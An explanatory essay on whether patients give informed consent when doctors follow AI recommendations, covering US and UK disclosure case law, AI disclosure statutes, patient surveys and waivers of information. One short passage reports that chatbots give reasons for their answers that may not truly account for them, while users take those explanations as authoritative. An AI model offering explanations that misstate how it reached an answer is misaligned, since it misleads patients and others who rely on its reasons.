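# Informed consent and the right to an explanation when people accept AI recommendations

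## The question and the ideas it rests on

Informed consent is permission that a competent person gives after learning and understanding what matters to a choice, free of control by others. Medicine treats it as both an ethical and a legal requirement. The term entered American case law in 1957, as Katz and Holder recount in *Informed Consent*, and the doctrine developed around a doctor who forms a judgment and a patient who accepts or refuses it. Now a doctor may pass on a recommendation from an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or a person may ask the system directly, and people often accept the answer without asking how the system reached it. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether this acceptance is still informed consent, and about whether anyone owes the person an explanation. The same dispute arises in lending, where banks rely on credit scores, but medicine has the fuller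 law on consent and most of the worked examples.

### One patient, three versions

The law review article *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) describes a hypothetical patient with prostate cancer. The two main approaches to the disease in the United States are active surveillance, which means watching the tumour and holding off treatment, and radical prostatectomy, which means removing the prostate. The patient's doctor recommends surgery and spends considerable time explaining the steps of the operation, the benefit of eliminating the tumour and the risks, including erectile dysfunction and urinary incontinence. She does not mention that she based her recommendation on the output of a machine-learning system, software that finds patterns in past cases. The system had analysed his age, tumour size and other details in his health record, and had recommended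 surgery over surveillance.

Cohen's story is more useful alongside two variants. Both keep the same man, tumour, system and doctor's account of the operation, and both end with him agreeing to surgery.

In version A, the doctor tells him that she consulted the system and offers to explain why it recommended surgery. He says he would rather not hear the explanation.

In version B, he knows that she consulted the system. He does not think to ask why the system favoured surgery, and she does not bring it up.

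In version C, which is Cohen's own, he does not know that the system had any part in the advice.

The man can end up knowing exactly the same things in A and B. But in A he has decided not to know more. That looks like a waiver of information, which is a person's decision not to receive information he has a right to, and medical law has rules for waivers. In B nobody has made such a decision. Katz and Holder point out that patients could always ask questions, and that the doctrine of informed consent added a duty on the doctor to volunteer the important risks and alternatives. The answer in B depends on how far that duty extends, since, as Cohen says of AI, "few patients will know to ask". Delegation would mean handing the decision itself to his doctor, and the man does not appear to have done that in any of the versions, since he still agrees to the surgery himself.

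The case was hypothetical in 2020, but something close to it now happens in clinics. The ArteraAI Prostate Test is for men with localized prostate cancer who are candidates for surgery, radiation or active surveillance, and doctors can order it in all 50 US states, according to its maker, Artera. *Registry launches to assess real-world clinical utility of ArteraAI Prostate Test* (Clarke, 2026) reports that researchers have begun enrolling patients to find out how the test's results change treatment choices in routine care. Unlike Cohen's system, the test makes no clinical recommendation; it predicts a man's risk of distant metastasis within ten years, a radiation oncologist, Dr. Royce, told The Hospitalist. The doctor still decides what to advise, although a high enough predicted risk may leave her little to decide.

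It is hard to say how many patients are in version C. Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, surveyed 3,488 US adults for the Pew Research Center in June 2026. Only 16% said that a doctor or other provider had ever used AI in their care, while 37% said no and 46% were not sure. Yet according to Healthcare Dive, 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals said they used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Some of the people who answered no are probably wrong, which would put them in version C, but we can't tell how many from these figures, because a hospital that uses predictive AI does not use it on every patient. Even among the people who said that a provider had used AI, only 22% felt they understood extremely or very well how it was used, and 32% felt they understood not too well or not at all.

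### What makes a yes informed consent

Writers on bioethics usually divide informed consent into five elements. *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) suggests there may be more consensus on this division than on any other topic in the literature. Competence is the ability to make the decision. Disclosure is what the professional tells the person, and understanding is what the person takes in. Voluntariness is freedom from control by others. Authorization, which many lists call "consent", is giving the professional permission to go ahead. *Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) expands the list to seven by adding the professional's recommendation of a plan and the patient's decision in favour of it.

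Nobody can disclose everything, so the doctor's duty covers material information, which is whatever a reasonable person in the patient's position, or this particular patient, would probably treat as significant to the choice. *A non-ideal authenticity-based conceptualization of personal autonomy* (Ahlin Marceta, 2018) gives the list from the field's standard textbook of what this typically means for a treatment: its nature and purpose, the alternatives, the risks and benefits, and the recommendation. A doctor could cover every item in all three versions. The list includes the recommendation but not where it came from, and version C raises the question of whether the origin should be included too.

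Disclosure matters mainly because it helps people understand what they are consenting to. Faden and Beauchamp point out that a physician who becomes a patient may already know everything relevant, and can then give well-informed consent without being told anything. For most people, though, disclosure is the only practical way to get that understanding, and certainly for the man in version C, who has no other way of finding out about the system.

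Authorizing something requires more than going along with it. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal does not authorize it, and a patient who yields to a doctor's orders may not be authorizing the treatment either. To authorize something is to take on responsibility for it while giving another person the right to carry it out, and the person authorizing it must understand that they are doing this. Many doctors and patients have thought of consent differently. In a 1982 US survey that Beauchamp and Faden cite, only 26% of physicians mentioned the patient's permission or agreement when asked what informed consent meant. Among the public, a popular answer was that it means letting the doctor do whatever is necessary or best.

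"Informed consent" also has two meanings, and which one is used can change the conclusion about each of the three versions. One is autonomous authorization, in which a person with substantial understanding, and substantially free of control by others, intentionally authorizes a professional to do something. The other, which Faden and Beauchamp call effective consent, is whatever satisfies the rules of a legal system or an institution. They imagine a nineteen-year-old who decides, after long thought, to give a kidney to her twin in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. Her authorization is autonomous but has no legal effect. Conversely, under a North Carolina statute they describe, a signed form counts as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient did not. So a finding about the law does not settle the ethical question.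 Cohen, for example, concludes that US doctors will generally not be liable for not telling patients about the use of AI, and he treats whether that is the right answer as a separate question.

The ethical question requires a definition of "autonomous". Autonomy is governing one's own choices, and the most widely used account of it is *Respect for Autonomy*, a chapter of the textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (Beauchamp and Childress, 2013). It requires that a person act intentionally, with understanding, and without controlling influences that determine the action. An act is intentional if it follows the person's own plan rather than happening by accident, and every act is either intentional or not. Understanding and freedom from control come in degrees. For example, a patient can understand more or less of what a surgeon says, and a threat can be more or less severe.

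Beauchamp and Childress therefore set a threshold of *substantial* understanding and *substantial* freedom from control, with the exact line depending on the kind of decision. They want the threshold to be attainable. They object to some philosophers' view that a choice is autonomous only if the person would endorse the desire behind it on reflection, because hardly anyone picking out snacks in a supermarket would qualify. They also hold that someone who chooses to accept an authority can be acting autonomously, and their prime example is following medical authority. This helps the man in versions A and B, but it is less clear that it helps him in version C, because he has chosen to follow his doctor and knows nothing of the system that she followed.

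### Who defers to whom

Deference here means adopting a recommendation because of its source, without judging the reasons for it. Three kinds matter, and they are easy to confuse because a single decision can involve more than one.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, gives the example of a patient who defers to a doctor, accepting a diagnosis because the doctor has medical expertise that the patient lacks. People often defer to lawyers and auditors in the same way, mostly without knowing in detail the reasons for the advice or judgment they accept.

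A clinician may defer to an AI system. Lange describes a doctor who adopts a system's diagnosis without knowing which features it weighed most heavily, and who then stops using her own medical reasoning. Hospitals and insurers can also influence how much a doctor defers. Cohen notes that a hospital might present the output only as information, or might make it a default, so that a doctor who disagrees has to record the disagreement, consult a colleague or appear before a committee. An insurer might pay only for the treatment that the system recommended.

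A person may also defer to an AI system directly, without a clinician. In AARP's survey of older Americans, *Artificial Intelligence Usage by Health Care Providers*, 23% had used a generative AI tool in connection with their own health care in the previous twelve months. Many of them were only looking up a diagnosis or a drug, which need not involve deference. But when someone does act on a chatbot's advice, usually no one involved has a doctor's duty to disclose.

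The man with prostate cancer defers at least partly to his doctor in every version. If she deferred to the system, he is relying on it too. In A and B he can see this. In C he believes he is relying on her trained judgment, and that belief is false to some unknown extent.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated advice and to discount, or stop looking for, evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it leads people to miss problems that a system fails to flag and to act on wrong advice, and there is evidence of it in AI-assisted medical diagnosis. It can affect the doctor in all three versions, but it can affect the man only in A and B, where he knows that some of the advice is automated.

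### Four things he could learn about the system

Cohen asks whether a doctor must disclose that AI helped guide the decision and, if so, how much detail she must give. There are several kinds of detail, so a person could learn four things in all.

1. That an AI system had a part in the advice.
2. How reliable the system is: how often it is right, for which patients, and where it tends to fail.
3. Why it gave this output in this case, for instance because of the man's age or the size of his tumour.
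4. How it works inside: the method by which it turns a health record into a recommendation.

Only the third item is an explanation in the strict sense, an account of why the system gave this output about this person. The others are facts that are the same for every patient whose doctor uses the system. A doctor may have good evidence that the system does well on men like this one and still not know why it favoured surgery for him.

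A system is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, either because its developers will not share how it works or because it is so complex that they cannot. Cohen takes this distinction from the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II. *High-reward, high-risk technologies?* reports that even experts find it difficult to understand how and why neural networks and some other methods arrive at a result. In version A, the doctor offers the man the system's reasons, but if the system is too complex to follow, she may not know those reasons.

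Chatbots pose a different problem, because they nearly always give reasons when a user asks for them. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that people treat both the answer and its purported explanation as authoritative. But the stated reasons explain the answer only if they truly account for it, and a patient has no easy way to check whether they do.

### Consent to what?

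When the man says yes, he might be doing something besides agreeing to an operation. Beauchamp and Childress consider a patient who signs a consent form without reading it. Depending on the context, we might say that this patient trusts the physician and autonomously authorizes the physician to proceed. But the patient has not autonomously authorized the procedure, because the patient lacks material information about it. The man with prostate cancer has heard all about the procedure, but he lacks information about the advice, and he lacks more of it in version C than in A or B.

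This gap may be harmless. Faden and Beauchamp wrote that where or how a proposal originates is "a matter of indifference" for informed consent. Taken at face value, that would mean the man gives informed consent to surgery in all three versions. But they were arguing against the view that doctor and patient must reach decisions together, and their own definition still requires substantial understanding. If the source of the advice bears on how likely surgery is to be right for him, a man who is wrong about the source may misunderstand what he is choosing.

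The patient could be consenting to the operation, to his doctor's judgment, or to a decision process that includes the AI system, and he could consent to one without the others. In which of versions A, B and C does he consent, and to what?

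## What patients must be told about an AI system's part in their care

A person can waive only what someone else owes them. In version A, the man with prostate cancer declined to hear why the system recommended surgery, which counts as a waiver only if his doctor had a duty to tell him. Whether she had that duty depends on the law of disclosure, which courts developed around the risks of operations, long before doctors could consult machine-learning systems.

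### Two standards of disclosure

US states divide about evenly between two standards for what a doctor must disclose, according to Cohen. Under the professional standard, a doctor must disclose what a reasonable practitioner would disclose in the same or similar circumstances, a formula from the Kansas Supreme Court's *Natanson v. Kline* (1960). Under the reasonable-patient standard, a doctor must disclose material information, regardless of what other doctors would disclose. The best-known statement of the patient standard is *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

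Jerry Canterbury was nineteen when he developed severe pain between his shoulder blades. A neurosurgeon, William Spence, told him he would need a laminectomy, an operation that removes the back part of a vertebra. Canterbury neither objected nor asked what it involved. His mother asked whether it was serious, and Spence replied "not anymore than any other operation". The day after the surgery Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and a few hours later he was paralysed from the waist down. He regained some movement, but he still needed crutches when the case came to trial nine years later. Spence testified that paralysis could be expected in about 1% of laminectomies even without a fall. He thought it bad practice to tell patients this, because it might put them off surgery they needed.

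The trial judge ruled for Spence without letting the jury decide. The D.C. Circuit reversed and ordered a new trial. It doubted that doctors had any real custom about disclosing risks, and it objected that a standard based on custom would let doctors alone decide what to reveal. The court instead required doctors to disclose material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable patient, in what the doctor knows or should know to be this patient's position, would probably give it weight when deciding whether to have the treatment. The doctor must cover the hazards of the treatment, the alternatives, and what will probably happen without treatment. The doctor need not mention every remote risk, or dangers most people already know about, such as infection.

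The UK reached a similar position much later, with the Supreme Court's decision in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting a large baby. Diabetic mothers had a 9–10% chance of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders cannot pass through the pelvis. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk. The chance of grave harm to the baby was very small (less than 0.1% for cerebral palsy or death caused by a trapped umbilical cord), and the obstetrician believed that if she told women about shoulder dystocia, "everyone would ask for a caesarean section". The baby's shoulder became stuck, and he was delivered twelve minutes after his head appeared. The lack of oxygen left him with cerebral palsy.

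Scottish courts had rejected the claim under the professional standard, but the UK Supreme Court abandoned that standard for disclosing risks. A doctor must now take reasonable care to make the patient aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable patient in the same situation would probably care about it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. A percentage alone cannot determine whether a risk is material, since the same small risk can matter much more to one patient than to another.

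The second part of the test bears on version B, in which the man never asks about the system. Montgomery had repeatedly said that she was worried about the baby's size but had not asked "specifically about exact risks", and the trial judge held this against her. The Supreme Court treated expressions of concern as relevant, as well as specific questions, and endorsed an Australian judge's warning against making too much of a patient's failure to ask. So if the man had told his doctor that he distrusted computers, he might be entitled to hear about the system even though he never asked.

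For most patients, though, either ruling is hard to apply to an AI system. Both courts considered the risks of a treatment and its alternatives, and the man in version C has been told about those. *Montgomery* also distinguishes working out the options and their risks, which is a matter of professional skill, from discussing the recommended treatment with the patient, which is subject to the patient's right to decide. A doctor who runs a patient's record through an AI system before seeing him seems to be doing the first, so her use of AI would be a professional matter that she need not mention. But the court was not thinking about software, and it may be a mistake to rely much on the distinction.

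### Why silence about AI is usually lawful in the United States

Cohen's argument against liability begins with what doctors already don't tell patients. A doctor who recommends a treatment may be drawing on half-remembered lectures, the habits of colleagues during her training, recent journal articles and the last thirty patients she saw. No court expects her to list these, and a patient would find it odd if she did. If an AI system's output is another influence of this kind, she need not list it either.

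The professional standard gives patients little help. It depends on what reasonable doctors do, and in 2020 hardly any doctors had used the technology, so there was no practice to judge a doctor against. The closest precedent was older software that helps doctors choose a treatment, and Cohen's impression was that few doctors told patients when they had used it.

The patient standard looks more promising, because a reasonable patient would surely want to know that a doctor had chosen his treatment by astrology or a Magic 8-Ball, the toy that gives random answers to questions. Cohen argues that an opaque AI system is different, even though the doctor cannot explain its answers. She has no good reason to think a Magic 8-Ball works, but she may have a good reason to trust the system, for instance because a regulator has reviewed it, much as she trusts an approved drug without having studied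 the trials. He then considers three other kinds of case, in which some courts have required doctors to disclose more than risks and benefits.

In *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), a patient was left quadriplegic by aneurysm surgery, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a reasonable person would have wanted to know how little experience the surgeon had with that operation. Some AI systems are meant to let an ordinary doctor perform like a specialist, and one might argue that such a doctor is unqualified without the system and should tell the patient so. But most courts have rejected the claim that doctors must disclose even their own inexperience, because they regard only information about the procedure as material. This makes the argument a poor basis for a duty to disclose AI.

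In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a patient had asked for Dr. Pirozzi, but two colleagues operated while Pirozzi was off duty. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that "a patient has the right to know who will operate". In *Hurley v. Kirk* (2017), the Oklahoma Supreme Court required a surgeon to get consent before letting a non-doctor perform significant parts of an operation. If an AI system has in effect made the recommendation, the patient has likewise received work the doctor did not do. Cohen would choose this substitution analogy if he had to argue the patient's side. It is strongest when the doctor adopts the output automatically. Its weakness is that these cases concern who carries out an operation, and patients may not have the same expectation about who contributes to the advice.

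**Conflicts of interest.** In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a doctor had not told his patient that he planned to develop a cell line from the patient's spleen. The California Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose personal interests that may affect their judgment. An AI system also affects a doctor's judgment, but doctors normally use it because it is supposed to help the patient, whereas a financial interest may conflict with the patient's interests.

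Cohen thinks the sceptics have the stronger case overall, but that a claim would be more plausible if the doctor falsely denied using AI when the patient asked, if the system was especially opaque or had an outsized role in the decision, or if the hospital adopted it to save money. Even then, he is unsure that a court would find liability. The prostate case comes close to the outsized-role situation because the doctor based her recommendation on the system's analysis. The claim is also helped by the fact that the case involves surgery, since some states require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures.

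Even if a patient showed that his doctor should have mentioned the system, under *Canterbury* he would also have to show that the undisclosed risk occurred and harmed him, and that a prudent person who knew of it would probably have refused the treatment. Suppose the man in version C becomes incontinent, which his doctor warned him could happen. He would have to argue that the undisclosed risk was a bad recommendation, that the recommendation was in fact bad, and that a prudent man who knew where it came from would have chosen surveillance. If the surgery goes well, he has no claim, even if he resents not being told about the system. The rarity of liability is therefore weak evidence about what doctors ought to say, and Cohen himself asks whether the law should change. He would nudge it towards disclosure when a hospital or insurer restricts the doctor's freedom to depart from the system's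 recommendation, or when she lacks good grounds for believing that the recommendation is right.

### The case for an Algorithmic Disclosure Rule

Rodriguez (2026) reads the same law the opposite way in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a Note in the Michigan Law Review. The Note opens with a patient whose trusted doctor tells her that an MRI scan showed no tumour. Weeks later she learns that an algorithm reached that conclusion. Nobody had to tell her, and if the algorithm had been wrong, nobody could have explained why.

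Rodriguez argues that non-human judgment is itself a material fact under *Canterbury*. Consent law assumes that a human made the diagnosis and could, at least in principle, explain the reasons for it. Courts already treat the identity of the decision-maker as important when one surgeon replaces another, when a trainee takes part, or when a hospital sends a scan elsewhere for reading. The proposed Algorithmic Disclosure Rule would require doctors to acknowledge AI once it plays a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision, rather than serving as a background tool. The rule would not require a technical explanation or entitle patients to veto the AI or insist on purely human care.

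Rodriguez and Cohen agree more than they first appear to, since a "meaningful participant" is similar to a system with an outsized role. They disagree about a system that is as reliable as the doctor and that she is free to overrule. Cohen thinks the patient in that case has little reason to care where the recommendation came from, but Rodriguez thinks the patient has a right to know who or what exercised authority over their care, however accurate the system is.

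The substitution cases can support either side. The Oklahoma court in *Hurley* mentioned that a non-doctor exposes the patient to a heightened risk of injury, which suggests that reliability is what matters. The New Jersey court in *Perna* emphasized the patient's choice of surgeon. One of Cohen's examples also supports Rodriguez. He imagines a urologist who diagnoses breast cancer without telling the patient his specialty, but who meets the standard of care. Cohen admits that the sense of wrongdoing may remain even then. If it does, people care about who is judging them for some reason besides the chance of error.

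Still, *Canterbury* defines materiality in terms of risks, and a court would have to extend it to cover the source of a judgment that adds no risk. The rule's threshold would also cause disputes. In radiology, AI systems reorder the queue of scans and flag suspected abnormalities before the radiologist looks, and it is unclear when a system that directs her attention becomes part of her diagnosis. The man's case is easier because his doctor relied on a system that named a treatment. The doctor would break the rule in version C but comply with it in versions A and B, since he knows in those versions that she consulted the system.

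In 1989 the bioethicist Howard Brody suggested a "transparency standard" that would require more of her. Under it, a doctor obtains consent by doing her usual thinking out loud, in language the patient can follow, and then answering his questions. This doctor would have to mention the AI system. She might also have to explain why it favoured surgery, which she could not do if the system were opaque. Cohen objects that doctors already fail this standard every day, because they do not mention the colleagues and articles they rely on.

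### Whether AI needs a rule of its own

Most ethicists appear to think that clinicians should disclose their use of AI. *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2025) connects that debate to worries about bias and opacity. But someone can share these worries and still think that ordinary consent law can handle them. If a system performs badly for a certain group, a patient from that group is more likely to get a wrong recommendation, and a reasonable person would find this significant whatever caused the error. Cohen gives the example of a breast cancer system that advises African-American women less well because its training data included too few of them. A doctor could have a duty to mention this even without a special rule about AI.

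Singling AI out for disclosure also has drawbacks. Every added disclosure takes time and makes the important ones harder to notice. A special warning may suggest danger where there is none. Cohen compares it to the special consent requirements for abortion, which legislators have often used to dissuade women from having one. If the system's advice is better than the doctor's unaided advice, patients who refuse it because of the warning will be worse off.

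This argument is persuasive about reliability, but it does less to answer Rodriguez, who claims that patients are entitled to know about the AI even when it performs well. Relying on the ordinary test also has a practical problem, because a patient who does not know a system was involved cannot ask how well it works for people like him.

Another objection is that disclosure can become a substitute for making sure that the system works. *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (Spector-Bagdady and London, 2025) points out that consent can make permissible what would otherwise be wrong, which makes it tempting to ask for consent to a tool with poor evidence behind it. The paper distinguishes a choice that properly depends on the patient's preferences, such as whether to talk to a mental health chatbot before making a therapy appointment, from a feature of the hospital that nobody can opt out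 of, such as an automated alert that a patient is at high risk of sepsis. Patients do not consent individually to a hospital's sterilization practices, and a hospital with bad ones could not excuse itself by telling them. The paper argues that the same is true of AI, so the hospital must establish that a system is safe, effective and fair before it makes sense to ask which uses patients should choose for themselves.

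Cohen finds the case for disclosure strong in one of his two situations, when a doctor lacks good grounds to trust the system's recommendation. Spector-Bagdady and London challenge this directly. They accept that a reasonable patient would want to know, but they hold that asking for consent does not make it acceptable to use a tool when there is credible reason to think it faulty. That seems right for a tool that probably does not work. The case is harder when a system is promising but unproven for a particular group and the alternatives are poor. Cohen compares this to offering a dying patient a drug that has worked on a different cancer. Here the patient's informed choice seems to be part of what would justify going ahead.

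### Does consent require knowing how it works?

People who think that doctors need not explain AI often point out that patients have always consented to treatments that nobody could explain. Cohen's example, aspirin, is out of date, since researchers showed in the 1970s that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. But doctors had by then been prescribing it for some seventy years, and it would be strange to say that their patients' consent was invalid because nobody knew how the drug worked. *Montgomery* also lends support to this view, since it held that a doctor does not fulfil her duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" that the patient cannot be expected to grasp.

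Diseases of unknown cause support the same point less than they seem to, because a doctor can still explain why she diagnosed one. People with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause, can consent to treatment for it. The doctor cannot say why a patient's lungs are scarring, but she can say why she thinks he has the disease: his scan shows a typical pattern, and she has looked for the known causes of scarring and found none. Similarly, a doctor in 1950 could not say how aspirin worked, but she could say that she was prescribing it because the patient had a fever.

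With an opaque prostate system, the doctor may be unable to give this second kind of answer and say why the system recommended surgery for this man rather than surveillance. The precedents show that consent does not require knowing how a system works inside. But doctors who prescribed aspirin or diagnosed idiopathic disease usually had reasons to give, so the precedents do not show that patients can consent without the reasons for a recommendation.

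Cohen describes a young doctor who phones a senior mentor about a difficult diagnosis. The mentor says the young doctor's instincts are all wrong and it is probably something else. The young doctor accepts this without quite understanding why, and tells the patient the new diagnosis but not about the call. Cohen is not sure whether this wrongs the patient. If it is acceptable, that must be because the young doctor has good reason to trust the mentor's judgment, and doctors could also have good reason to trust a well-tested AI system.

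Patients need to know what an AI system is designed to achieve, even if it has a good record. For a man with prostate cancer, the choice between surgery and surveillance depends partly on how he weighs a smaller risk from the cancer against the risk of impotence and incontinence. A system designed to maximize expected survival could be right about survival every time and still recommend surgery to a man who would rather accept some risk than lose sexual function. His doctor could tell him in a sentence what the system was designed to achieve, even if she didn't know how it reached its recommendation.

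### What patients want to hear

Materiality depends on what a reasonable patient would find significant, so surveys of patients are relevant evidence. In the Pew survey of June 2026, Yam and colleagues asked US adults how important it was that a doctor or other provider "tells them if they are using AI in their healthcare". Of those surveyed, 72% said it was extremely or very important, 16% somewhat important, and 7% not too or not at all important. When asked about particular tasks, 81% said that a provider or their office should tell them if AI is used to analyse medical scans. The share was also 81% for making a diagnosis, 80% for explaining lab results, 72% for taking notes during an appointment, 64% for ordering prescription refills and 56% for scheduling appointments.

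These large majorities do not show that AI is material in the legal sense, which depends on whether the information would be significant to someone deciding whether to accept a treatment. More than half of the respondents wanted to be told even if software had booked their appointment, though hardly anyone would refuse an operation for that reason. They seem to have wanted, more broadly, to know what is going on or to have some control over it. 63% said that they would like more say over whether AI is used in their care, and only 21% were comfortable with the say they had. To measure materiality, Cohen suggests giving people the same medical scenario with and without the information about AI and seeing whether their decisions differ. Even that would not be conclusive, because the legal standard is based on a reasonable patient, and a court may decide that some common reactions are unreasonable.

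Doctors have taken up AI quickly. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) reports that 81% of physicians in the American Medical Association's 2026 survey said they used AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. The 81% includes 72% who used at least one of the seventeen applications on the survey's list and 9% who were not sure which ones their practices used. That 9% is a problem for any duty of disclosure, because doctors cannot tell patients about systems they cannot identify. The growth in use also weakens Cohen's 2020 point that AI was too new for doctors to have any settled practice. A practice may now be forming, but the professional standard depends on how many doctors who use AI mention it to patients, which these figures do not measure.

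### Statutes

Several legislatures have begun to settle by statute what courts have left open. The Texas law comes closest to addressing the prostate case. Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations based on the patient's record, and requires them to tell patients that they use it. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, is narrower, covering only messages about a patient's clinical information that generative AI has written. These must include a notice that AI wrote them and instructions for reaching a human. The notice is unnecessary if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message, and the law does not apply to a doctor who consults a system and then gives the advice herself. In Italy, article 7 of Law 132 of 2025 gives patients a right to know that AI is being used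 in their care, separately from the duties in European data protection law and the EU's AI Act.

Illinois's August 2025 law on AI in therapy defines consent in detail but exempts physicians. It requires disclosure of the specific tool and its specific purpose, and does not accept a general intake form that mentions AI among unrelated material. Travis Gilly notes, in an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Gilly on Consent to Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the law therefore applies to a psychiatric nurse but not to a psychiatrist. Gilly argues that this cannot be an oversight, because the legislators had a clear standard in front of them when they wrote the exemption.

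The doctor in version C would therefore break the law in Texas, though probably not in a state with only the common law of consent. In version A she has already told the man that she used the system, which is all that Texas requires. He declined the system's reasons for recommending surgery, which none of these statutes requires her to give.

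## When the law lets a patient decline information

In version A, the man with prostate cancer says he would rather not hear why the system recommended surgery. Patients were asking not to be told the risks of operations long before doctors used AI. The law usually lets a patient decline information that the doctor would otherwise have to give, and a doctor who then withholds it has a defence if the patient sues. It is hard to decide what counts as declining, because any doctor who failed to mention the risks could say that the patient had not wanted to hear them.

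### Where the rule comes from

Ralph Cobbs entered a California hospital in 1964 with an ulcer in the first part of his small intestine. His surgeon, Dudley Grant, explained the operation but none of its risks. The day after Cobbs went home, he began to bleed internally, and Grant had to remove his spleen. Ulcer surgery of this kind injures the spleen about 5% of the time. Cobbs then developed a second ulcer and had half his stomach removed.

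In *Cobbs v. Grant* (1972), Justice Mosk wrote for the California Supreme Court that a doctor need not disclose risks to a patient who asks not to hear them. This was one of the rules he set out for a second trial. The court had overturned the jury's award because the jury might have based it on a finding that Grant operated carelessly, for which there was no good evidence. Nothing in the opinion suggests that Cobbs had made such a request, so the court stated the rule without applying it. Mosk added that once a patient produces evidence of non-disclosure, the doctor must produce evidence to justify it. A doctor who relies on a waiver therefore needs some evidence that the patient made one.

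*Section 2805-D* (2014) of New York's Public Health Law gives doctors two defences. A doctor can show that the patient promised to have the treatment whatever the risk, or that the patient said he did not want the information he was entitled to. Strictly speaking, only the second is a waiver, because a patient can be determined to have surgery and still want to know the risks.

Georgia requires patients who don't want to be told about a procedure to say so in writing. Its courts recognized no doctrine of informed consent until 1988, according to LSU Law's *Albany Urology Clinic brief*, and the current doctrine comes from a statute. The Georgia Code (2022), in *Disclosure of Certain Information to Persons Undergoing Certain Surgical or Diagnostic Procedures*, lists six things that a doctor must disclose before surgery under general anaesthetic and some other procedures, unless the patient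 has made that request: the diagnosis, the nature and purpose of the procedure, its material risks, its likelihood of success, the practical alternatives, and the prognosis if the patient refuses.

In Britain the right to decline information comes from *Montgomery*. In response to the objection that some patients would rather trust their doctors than hear about every risk, the UK Supreme Court said that a person can decide not to hear about risks, just as she can ignore the leaflet that comes with her medicine. A doctor need not discuss the risks with a patient who makes this wish clear. Deciding whether she has made it clear takes judgment but not medical expertise, so a doctor who misjudges it presumably cannot defend herself by showing that other doctors would have done the same.

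Some European texts state the right more directly. Under section 630e(3) of the German Civil Code, a doctor need not inform a patient who has expressly waived the information. Article 10(2) of the Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on biomedicine, gives people a right to know any information collected about their health and protects their wish not to know it. The American and British rules only excuse a doctor's silence, but Article 7:449 of the Dutch Civil Code requires it once a patient has indicated that he does not want the information, unless the harm that silence could do to him or to others outweighs his interest in not knowing.

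### Silence is not a waiver

The man in version B doesn't ask for information, but he never says he doesn't want it. In footnote 36 of *Canterbury*, the D.C. Circuit rejected the idea that a patient must ask for information before the doctor has to give it. Doctors have "a duty to volunteer, if necessary, the information the patient needs". A patient might keep quiet because he is confused, frightened by the hospital, in awe of the doctor or ashamed to ask, and few patients could identify the right questions without some explanation first. Patients also come from very different backgrounds, so a rule that favoured those who knew what to ask would be unfair to the rest. Marc Ginsberg's law review article *Informed Consent* (2019) describes the footnote as the best evidence that American law treats informed consent mainly as a matter of what the doctor discloses.

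British judges took longer to reach this view. In *Sidaway* (1985), the decision that *Montgomery* displaced, Lord Diplock thought that a doctor who followed accepted practice had to say more only if the patient asked. The UK Supreme Court called the weight that *Sidaway* gave to patients' questions "profoundly unsatisfactory". Patients who know little about a risk are less able to ask about it, so the rule gave the least help to those who most needed information. Courts also had to distinguish questions from expressions of worry, which was the problem in Montgomery's own case. Most patients also find doctors at least a little intimidating, which can discourage them from asking.

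These arguments seem stronger when the information is about AI. Anyone facing surgery knows it can go wrong and can ask what might happen. But a patient may not know that an AI system can perform worse for people of his age or ethnic group, or that somebody had to choose which outcome it would optimize.

Under footnote 36, the doctor must volunteer any material information, but this does not create a duty to explain AI. In version B, she may be entitled to say nothing about the system's reasons, but only because they were not material. If a court decided that they were, she could not defend her silence by pointing out that the patient never asked.

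*Montgomery*'s comparison with the medicine leaflet suggests that doing nothing could sometimes be a choice. A person who throws the leaflet away tells nobody that she is declining it, but she has the information in her hand and knows roughly what it is. If the hospital had given the man a page about the system and he had thrown it away unread, his silence would look more like a decision. This reads a lot into a passing remark, though. The court also warned that a doctor does not fulfil her duty by routinely demanding a signature on a consent form, and a hospital that handed out a page it expected no one to read would be doing much the same thing.

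### What makes a waiver valid

None of these sources gives a full list of conditions, but under most of them the patient is expected to raise the subject first. In California and Georgia, the patient has to ask not to be told. New York requires only an assurance, which a patient could give in reply to a doctor's question.

A lawsuit in Georgia shows why it matters who proposes the waiver. *Lawsuit questions use of informed consent waiver* (1999), a trade report for hospital risk managers, describes the case of Stacey Mullen, who had surgery for endometriosis in Atlanta and signed a form headed "Waiver of Right to Receive Information". She said she had never asked for it. Her surgeon's lawyer agreed that it was a mistake, explaining that the hospital kept the waivers in a stack next to the ordinary consent forms and the surgeon had picked up the wrong one. The lawyer also said that the surgeon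 had discussed the risks with her. The judge nevertheless ruled that the form barred her claim about consent.

Neither side claimed that Mullen had wanted to give up the information, yet her waiver had legal effect. Faden and Beauchamp's distinction between effective consent and autonomous authorization evidently applies to waivers too. One trial judge's ruling under an unusual statute is weak evidence of what other courts would do, but it shows that a signed waiver can make it look as though a patient made a decision when she did not.

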